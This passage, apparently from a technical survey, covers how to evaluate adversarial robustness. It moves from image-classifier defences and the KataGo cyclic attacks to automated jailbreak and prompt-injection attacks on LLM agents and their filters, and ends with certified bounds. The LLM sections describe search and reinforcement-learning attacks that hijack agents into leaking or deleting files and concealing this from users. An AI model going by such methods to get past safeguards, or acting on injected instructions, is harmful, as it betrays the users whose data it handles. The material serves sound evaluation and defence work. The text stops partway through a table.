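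The anti-adversary defence could not have worked even in principle, because it makes the classifier more confident in the label it already gives, which can't correct a wrong label. It does flatten the scores, which hinders PGD and Square Attack. But under RayS, an attack that uses only the labels, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence.

SOAP runs five steps of purification for each of eleven budgets and keeps the most successful result. Attacking it required a better gradient than the usual form of BPDA provides, because that form treats the purification as if it left the image unchanged and uses only the gradient at the final image. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate images too, so that the attack pushed the whole sequence towards a wrong label. With 1,000 steps, this reduced accuracy to 3.7%. ADP's steps have ordinary gradients, so attacking it needed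 no approximation, although its designers had used one. Ten attack steps with 200 random draws each were enough to halve the claimed accuracy.

### The cost of attacking through the defence

These attacks are expensive because every attack step has to run the whole defence. Suppose that a defence takes 10 inner steps to purify an image and makes random choices, so the attacker averages over 20 draws. An attack of 100 steps then needs

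100 attack steps × 20 random draws × 10 inner steps = 20,000 passes per image

where each pass runs a network forwards and backwards. The same attack on a fixed classifier needs 100 passes. Testing 1,000 images takes 20 million passes instead of 100,000.

Croce and colleagues suggest that this could become an advantage if the defender's extra computation forces even more on the attacker. The inner steps multiply both sides' computation by ten, and the defender has to run them on every ordinary query. The random draws multiply the attacker's computation by twenty, while the defender needs only one draw per query. Random draws therefore burden an attacker while requiring much less computation from the defender than inner steps do, as long as the attacker can't resubmit an image until it works.

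Needing more computation per image may deter a spammer who needs thousands of adversarial images, but not someone who needs one. It may also lead testers to use fewer steps, random draws or images, which would make the defence look stronger than it is.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that learns to generate images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean images before classification. Their defence, DiffPure, first adds noise to the input:

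noisy image = √α × (input image) + √(1 − α) × (random noise)

If α is 0.9, for example, the result is 0.95 times the image plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is far larger than an adversarial change of 8/255. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Adding more noise hides the adversarial change better but also hides more of the image, so the designers must choose an amount in between.

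DiffPure works with an existing classifier and doesn't have to be trained against a particular attack. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 89.02% and a robust accuracy of 70.64% under AutoAttack. In their comparison, the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra training data had a robust accuracy of 65.24%.

The gradient was hard to compute because DiffPure takes about 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, and ordinary gradient computation has to store the intermediate results of all of them. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation to approximate the gradient. They averaged over 20 random draws and attacked 512 images. By the formula above, 100 attack steps against such a defence would take 200,000 passes per image.

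BPDA is a poor substitute here because it treats the diffusion model as leaving the image unchanged. As *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains, a diffusion model noticeably changes even clean images. In Nie and colleagues' own tests, BPDA with averaging left 81.40% accuracy, about 11 points more than AutoAttack did.

Later researchers tried to compute better gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) computed them directly through a simplified version of the purification. *ADBM* (2024) found that the tests were still too weak and used full gradients with many more draws. Its attack saved memory through checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed.

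Even checkpointing is easy to get wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined earlier implementations and found these problems:

- Testers averaged over too few random draws, so the gradients were unreliable.
- Rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass.
- The backward pass could use different random noise from the forward pass, which matters for some variants of the defence.
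- Some variants use the original image to guide the purification, and the code ignored this route when it computed the gradient.
- One implementation of an approximate gradient contained an error.

They also objected to how testers counted successes. Most earlier tests purified the final adversarial image once and checked the label. If each purification has a 10% chance of leading to a wrong label, the defence passes this test 90% of the time, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had already warned that single checks understate this risk.

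Correcting the gradients and changing the counting rule had these effects on DiffPure:

| Gradient and counting rule | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adjoint gradients, one purification | 70.64% |
| Corrected gradients, one purification | 48.05% |
| Corrected gradients, any of 20 purifications of the final image fails | 30.86% |
| Corrected gradients, any of 10 purifications fails at any attack step | 17.19% |
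| Corrected gradients, majority vote of 10 purifications | 39.45% |

The rows differ in more than the gradient and the rule. The last two use a larger classifier, and Kassis and colleagues tested only 256 images. At 40% accuracy, that sample size gives a margin of error of about six points, which is too small to explain the drops.

The right rule depends on how people use the system. A spammer can retry many times, so one failure of the filter is enough. A login system may block a user after a few attempts. A majority vote removes much of the advantage of retrying, but it needs about 1,000 denoising steps for each answer. Even then, its measured accuracy is 39.45%, lower than the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under AutoAttack using a single pass per answer.

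An incomplete gradient made the MimicDiffusion defence look much more robust than it was. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Computing the gradient through this guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out unless the programmer asks for them. The designers had reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing gradient, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote and to 2.73% when any misclassification across 128 purifications counted as a failure.

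Researchers disagree about why DiffPure remains partly robust. Nie and colleagues argued that noise washes out the adversarial change and that the diffusion model then restores a natural image. Kassis and colleagues reply that the diffusion model is a neural network, so an attack with correct gradients can steer it towards images that the classifier gets wrong. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the robustness to randomness. Nie and colleagues' data support this: a version of DiffPure that removes the noise without further randomness kept a robust accuracy of only 39.86%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also finds that purification rarely restores the original image, and more often smooths or redirects the adversarial change.

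An attack with a different threat model does more damage. Kassis and colleagues made smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels, which random noise hides less well, and limited them with a learned measure of visual similarity instead of ε. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3% even with a majority vote of 128 purifications, though this does not show how accurate the defence would be against changes limited to 8/255. *TARO* (2026) introduces a purifier that reportedly stays much more accurate under this attack, while a version of DiffPure fell to 0.0% accuracy in the same test. The evidence for the new purifier comes from its own designers, as did the early evidence for DiffPure.

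### Defences that remember past queries

A black-box search such as Square Attack sends many queries, most of which look alike. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting this pattern. The service stores its recent queries, converts each into a list of features and measures how close a new query is to the stored ones. If too many stored queries are too close to the new one, it flags the user. The defence detects the search for an adversarial example, so it doesn't have to recognise the example itself. Chen and colleagues argued that remembering queries gives defenders a much-needed advantage.

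They also introduced the first attack on such defences, query blinding, which disguises the queries so that the service doesn't recognise them as a sequence. A later attack adapts to the defence more closely. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) describes Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), which has two stages:

1. Send some initial queries to learn how different two images must be to avoid detection.
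2. Continue an ordinary black-box attack, but choose queries that are far enough apart to avoid detection and still make progress.

OARS can modify many existing attacks. Against four defences, including the original one and a later system called Blacklight, the modified attacks did much better than the standard versions and query blinding. Each refusal by the defence helps the attacker by revealing something about the threshold.

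A stricter threshold would force the attacker to space the queries further apart, but it would also flag more ordinary users, such as someone uploading several photographs of the same scene. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on how many attacks such a defence can detect at a given false-alarm rate. On a service with a million ordinary queries a day, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate means 1,000 wrongly flagged queries.

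Robust accuracy alone describes these defences poorly, because one user may get an answer and another a refusal for the same image. A useful test reports how often the attack succeeds within a given number of queries and accounts, along with the false-alarm rate. It should also specify what happens after an alarm, since an attacker can recover more easily from a refused query than from a banned account. These defences can also miss transfer attacks, which may need only one query and so leave no sequence to detect.

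### Defences retrained after each attack

A defender can also wait for an attack, add it to the training data and release a new version. The clearest long-running example is KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo plays at a superhuman level, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a program which plays Go badly can beat it with a strategy called the cyclic attack. KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small group, and the attacker surrounds and captures the ring. One of the researchers learned to use the attack without a computer's help.

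KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the improved versions. An adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. The win rate plays the part of the attack success rate, and "visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move:

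| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | Second cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Second cyclic attack | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift attack | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Third cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Third cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |

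The gift attack tricks KataGo into giving away two stones where the rules then forbid it to recapture. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and the second cyclic attack to the training data, and by May both had almost stopped working. The third cyclic attack uses a larger, longer ring. A person who knows how these attacks work can easily defend against all of them, so KataGo seems to have learned to counter particular shapes without learning the general idea.

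KataGo's developer used adversarial positions in well under 1% of training games. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a more intensive version, in which an adversary and a defender took turns training for nine rounds and 18% of the defender's games were against the latest adversary. With 256 visits, each new defender quickly learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time. But the final adversary won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The retraining also seems to have weakened the defender's ordinary play, since the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games.

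Changing the network's architecture did not solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, and a new cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games.

### What each change costs the attacker

Defenders can argue that even if every version has weaknesses, frequent changes make finding new attacks take too much effort. Some of the Go results support this argument. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that started from an early, non-cyclic version of the original attack and had no access to the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training had stopped helping.

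This argument is weak because attackers rarely have to start again. The third cyclic attack began from an adversary trained against an older KataGo and took another 293 days of computing on one data-centre graphics processor. A hundred such processors could do this in about three days if the work divides evenly, whereas the two KataGo versions were five months apart. Including all its earlier training, the adversary used 9% as much computing as KataGo. Switching at random between versions would not have helped much in the nine-round experiment. The versions shared a weakness, unlike the two classifiers in the game above, and the final adversary could beat every earlier defender as well.

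A successful attack can refute a claim about the version tested, and a failed attack is evidence about that version only. Rerunning old attacks on a new version is especially uninformative. Against the May 2024 version of KataGo, for example, the two known attacks won 3% and 0% of games, while a new attack won 75%. The same applies to a language-model filter that its developer updates after each reported attack.

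To test the whole updating process, a tester has to let the attacker adapt to each new version and record the computation, queries and time needed to succeed again. Updating helps only if adapting takes longer than the interval between updates or uses more resources than a success is worth. Like measured robust accuracy, these measurements can make a defence look better than it is, because a more efficient attack may need fewer resources.

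## Automated attacks on the defences of language models

Many developers test a language model's defences only against attacks that were known when they built the defences, as designers of image defences once did. Stronger tests are harder to define for text than for images, because text has no natural perturbation budget and someone has to judge whether an attack succeeded.

### What changes when the input is text

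The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read. The main targets are agents that can use tools, because a hijacked agent can send private files to a stranger or delete them. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls this indirect form of prompt injection "agent hijacking".

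Changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range keeps a picture of a cat looking like a cat, but no agreed measure of distance preserves the meaning of text in the same way. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. A jailbreak also has no original input that the attacker must stay close to. Testers therefore usually limit which text the attacker controls, such as the body of one email, and let the attacker write anything there.

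Gradient attacks also take much more computation on text than on images, because text can only change by whole word pieces. In its usual form, greedy coordinate gradient takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a suffix of 20 word pieces, far more than AutoAttack uses on an image.

Finally, a program can check whether an attack on an image classifier has succeeded, because success means the label is wrong. Deciding whether a language model's reply gives real help with a crime takes judgement, and testers usually leave that decision to another language model.

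### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tests twelve defences of four types:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction that a program has optimised against known attacks.
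- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to flag suspicious text.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs.

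The attacks fell into four families, which all work by repeatedly proposing a text, scoring the result and building on the best attempts. The gradient attack was greedy coordinate gradient, which the researchers considered unreliable and used only on RPO. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model had five tries per session to improve its text, and training then adjusted its weights to favour whatever had scored well. In the search attack, the weights stayed fixed while one language model rewrote promising earlier texts, another graded the results from 1 to 10, and a program kept a varied pool of candidates. This attack could query the target up to 800 times per case. The fourth family was a competition with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

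Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases and the gradient attack in 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to get past the defence's check and make the model do a different task. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence.

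### Fixed prompts against adaptive attacks

The other eight defences were tested against prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with tools such as email and a calendar. AgentDojo includes fixed attack texts, so their results can be compared directly with those of an adaptive search. Against Meta-SecAlign, the fixed attacks succeeded in 2% of cases in its designers' own evaluation, while the adaptive search succeeded in 96%.

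Meta-SecAlign is a retrained version of Llama-3.3-70B, so comparing it with the original shows what the training achieved. In Nasr and colleagues' own tests, one fixed attack text succeeded in 35% of cases against the original and 5% against Meta-SecAlign. When the attacker searched for a text that worked, the rates were 100% and 96%. The training still slowed the attacker, raising the median number of queries before a success from 14 to 37.

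Nasr and colleagues combined the remaining seven defences with several models. These are the attack success rates for two of them, with the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed text | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: search | Gemini: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
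| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A tester who used only that text would have concluded that the undefended model was safe, although the search succeeded against it in 75% of cases.

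PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but with it the Gemini agent completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. A filter that blocks much of an agent's normal work will also stop some attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small advantage if designers reduced false alarms to an acceptable level.

The study concludes that prompting defences add no robustness. The Gemini results support this, but Spotlighting seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini, lowering the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Each rate comes from about 80 cases, which gives a margin of error of up to 11 points. The search's results also vary a lot between runs, so a single run can't settle the question.

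None of the twelve defences makes an agent plan its actions before it reads untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left out defences of this kind because injected text can't change an existing plan, so most of their attacks would have been certain to fail. Such defences suit only some tasks, however. For example, an agent can't plan in advance how to respond to emails if the right action depends on what they say.

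### People against search programs

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. On each one, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on only 20 (69%).

This comparison favours people because it pools the successes of everyone who tried, often hundreds of participants, and compares them with a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search scored higher than the other two. Repeated runs would probably have raised the search's score, just as restarts help PGD. The result shows that a large group of people can find attacks that one automated run misses, but it doesn't show that a typical expert is better than the program.

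The competition also shows why success rates per submission are a poor way to compare defences. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting. On a different task, the rate rose from 9.3% without a defence to 23.8% with PromptGuard. It is more likely that different people attempted the two versions, or that they reused texts that had already worked, than that a filter more than doubled the effect of an attack.

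### The 2026 competition results

Gray Swan, a security company, has since run larger competitions with government institutes and AI developers. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) describes one that drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, of which over 60,000 succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one in which participants also had to hide the attack from the user. For example, an agent might mark an important email as read and then leave it out of a normal-looking summary for the user.

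In this competition, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes continued at a roughly steady rate throughout, so participants hadn't run out of working attacks when the competition ended.

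Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed test set collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable. The organisers published only attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. This limits misuse but makes the public set a poor test for closed models.

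Participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any extra filters. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. This is misleading, because better attackers might succeed more often under the same conditions.

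Soon afterwards, OpenAI ran GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, on its own copy of the competition. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. OpenAI made this comparison itself, and people had less opportunity to attack GPT-5.1 because it joined the competition partway through and was one of 13 targets. Even so, humans may no longer have the lead over automated attackers that was found in 2025.

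The competition is now held repeatedly, so its attacks stay more current than those in a fixed benchmark. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

### When the judge is wrong

A test that relies on a judge can make a model look either too robust or too weak, whereas a robustness test on images can only make it look too robust. Suppose every attack on a model fails, but the judge wrongly counts 1 attempt in 200 as a success. After 12,000 attempts, the judge will have recorded about 60 successes, or 0.5%, the same rate as for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition.

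An automated attacker makes this problem worse because it searches for anything that raises its score, including the judge's mistakes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the reinforcement learning attacker got a high score through endless repetition, which showed no real weakness in StruQ. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand. The automatic checks in their human competition also made errors, so people ruled on disputed results.

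Dziemian and colleagues reduced their reliance on a language-model judge. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most of them, a language model also scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. The researchers based this threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

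The definition of success affects the results as much as the judge's accuracy does. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the success rate was 8.5% because its reply also met the other criteria in only about half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 met them in only about a quarter of the cases where it took the harmful action. A user whose files an agent has deleted may care little whether the agent admits it, so the higher rates, which count every harmful action, are more relevant to that user.

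The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from submissions. Participants could try a text privately before submitting it to the judges, and they submitted 67,634 of their attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

An attack's success also depends on chance, because a model may respond differently to the same text each time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. In another competition, Gray Swan counted an attack only if it succeeded in every one of several test cases. This rule identifies reliable attacks but understates the risk from an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

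### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, this is 1% for one attempt, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

The same formula shows how little a run of failures proves. Suppose that 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail. The largest p that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

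(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.3%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%. But at exactly that rate, the next 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of including a success.

The bound also applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as those in the test. If the tester sampled from a list of old jailbreaks, the bound doesn't cover a new jailbreak, which might work every time. It also doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who doesn't choose attacks at random.

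Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark that uses strong attacks. The last column shows what the formula would predict from the single-attempt rate:

| Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

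The gap probably arises because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose that half of the scenarios are impossible to break and each attempt on the other half has a 10% chance of succeeding. The average success rate is then 5% for one attempt, 33% for ten and 50% for a hundred, after which more attempts hardly help. A single-attempt rate therefore can't predict what a persistent attacker will achieve, so testers have to measure success at several numbers of attempts.

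An adaptive attacker's attempts may depart from the formula in the other direction, because later attempts are more likely to succeed if the attacker learns something about the defence from each failure.

### How developers report attempts

Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, give success rates for different numbers of attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures from the card for Claude Opus 5. On an indirect prompt injection benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. These are the rates within 15 attempts:

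| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Other developers have caught up since then. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan's public tracker in December 2026. The chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures may understate the risk from an adaptive attacker, who could use each failed attempt to improve the next.

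OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 instead gives averages over attacks by GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and 3.77% of indirect ones. The 3.77% average could mean that attacks succeed about once in 27 attempts in every scenario, or that they always succeed in about one scenario in 27 and never in the others. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker would succeed at least once in 44% of scenarios in the first case and 3.77% in the second.

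Results against GPT-Red may also be too favourable if OpenAI trained the tested models on GPT-Red's attacks. A system can learn to resist one attacker but remain vulnerable to others, as KataGo did. A new model may also be less robust than the one before it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that OpenAI found these two models' resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

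A card that mentions many attempts may still report only the average success rate per attempt. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts may be much higher.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If these are a fair sample, the share of similar scenarios that the same attackers could break is probably below about 2.3%. This is a strong result but well short of a solution, because a different attacker might do better in the same scenarios.

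### Filters and realistic attack budgets

Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers. Their results only partly support this argument. The fixed text, which is about as unsophisticated as an attack can be, succeeded in 30% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a filter, 28% with Model Armor and 26% with PromptGuard. Protect AI halved the rate and PIGuard reduced it to zero, but with either one, the agent could do only 39% of its ordinary tasks.

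Developers' own safeguards seem to work better. In Anthropic's browser test, the newest safeguards cut the share of successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. They may help less against a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The two tests use different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't reveal exactly how fast the benefit shrinks as attempts increase.

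Whether such protection is good enough depends on the resources a real attacker has. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. In the search attacks that succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Almost anyone could make that many queries, which weakens the objection that few criminals would use as much computing power as the researchers assume.

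The assumption about feedback is easier to dispute. The search program had access to the agent's responses and, when it attacked a filter, to the filter's confidence score. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger's agent normally sees neither. They may be able to practise on their own account with the same product, but can't be sure the stranger's agent has the same tools, instructions and filters.

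The number of attempts also varies with the attacker's aim. A spy who wants one company's files may get only a few chances before someone notices, while a fraudster can send the same text to the agents of 10,000 people. At the 0.2% success rate that Anthropic measured for a single attempt on Claude Opus 5, about 20 of those attacks would succeed.

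## What a failed attack leaves open, and what proofs can settle

A certificate settles for one image what a failed attack leaves open, because it proves that no allowed change alters the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. Some robust images may lack a proof only because nobody has found one, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

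certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

### Closing in from both sides

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, introduced CROWN-IBP, a training method that makes a network's robustness easier to prove. For one of their MNIST networks, Croce and Hein give a certified accuracy of 93.32% at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and they measured 93.96% under AutoAttack. The 10,000 test images divide as follows:

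| Status | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any change | 162 |
| Right at first, but AutoAttack found an adversarial example | 442 |
| Undecided | 64 |
| Certified | 9,332 |

The true robust accuracy on these images lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, and no future attack can push it below the lower figure. The remaining uncertainty is about as large as the sampling error, which is roughly half a point for a test set of this size. (The CROWN-IBP paper's main table gives 92.98% for its best network at this budget, so the two figures may describe different versions.)

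A weaker attack would have left more images undecided. The best of AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced accuracy only to 94.88%, which would have left 156 images between the two bounds. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 93.97%.

MNIST is unusually easy to defend. Nearly all its pixels are black (0) or white (1), so a change of at most 0.3 leaves the black ones no higher than 0.3 and the white ones no lower than 0.7. A network can undo most of the attack by checking which side of 0.5 each pixel is on. This doesn't work for colour photographs, where many pixels have intermediate values.

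### The gap on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading RobustBench model keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and has no comparable certified figure, so nobody can prove how much of that accuracy is real. Networks trained for certification do much worse. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for several, using a program that had up to 1,000 seconds per image to find either a proof or an adversarial example:

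| Network and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| CNN-7, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones. For each network at 8/255, the two bounds are little more than a point apart. The gap of about 40 points is between different networks, because those that best resist attacks have no useful certificates and those with certificates are much less accurate. At 2/255, the two bounds can be far apart even for a single network, as in the last row.

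Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, have scored higher than 35.49%, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes them as the undisputed leaders at this budget. Ordinary networks have improved slowly since 2019, when CROWN-IBP reached 33.06%.

### How bounds pass through a network

The simplest method of proof is interval bound propagation. It starts from the range that each colour value may take and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, then

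new centre = W × (old centre) + b

new half-width = |W| × (old half-width)

where |W| means the weights without their signs. Most of these networks then apply a step called ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so the method applies it to both ends of each range. If the correct logit minus each wrong logit has a range entirely above zero, the image has a certificate.

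Suppose a tiny network has one input x, which an attacker can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and two neurons, a = 2x and b = x. The answer is right if a − b − 0.25 is positive. Since a − b equals x, the lowest possible value is 0.15 and the network is robust. Interval bounds put a between 0.8 and 1.2 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest value they allow is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the proof fails. This calculation combines the lowest a with the highest b, although no single x produces both.

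Linear bound propagation, the basis of the CROWN method, writes each bound as a linear function of the input. In the example, it finds that a − b − 0.25 = x − 0.25, which is at least 0.15. When a ReLU neuron's input z could be negative or positive, the method has to approximate the neuron's output. If z lies between −1 and 3, the output is never above the line 0.75z + 0.75. This line is exact at both ends but 0.75 too high at z = 0, and such errors build up from layer to layer.

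Splitting the problem reduces the errors. In the example, intervals alone succeed if the program treats x from 0.4 to 0.5 and x from 0.5 to 0.6 separately, because the lowest values are then 0.05 and 0.15. For a large network, the program usually splits on an uncertain neuron, since ReLU is exactly linear once the sign of z is fixed. This strategy, called branch and bound, is complete if the program keeps splitting until it has settled every case, meaning that with unlimited time it finds either a proof or an adversarial example. But 50 uncertain neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. The problem is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect any method to be fast on every network.

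An incomplete method stops early, and its failure says as little about the network as an attack's failure does. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to have good interval bounds, then computed certificates for the same networks in three ways:

| Method of proof | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 89.32% | 26.66% |
| CROWN | 34.74% | 17.32% |
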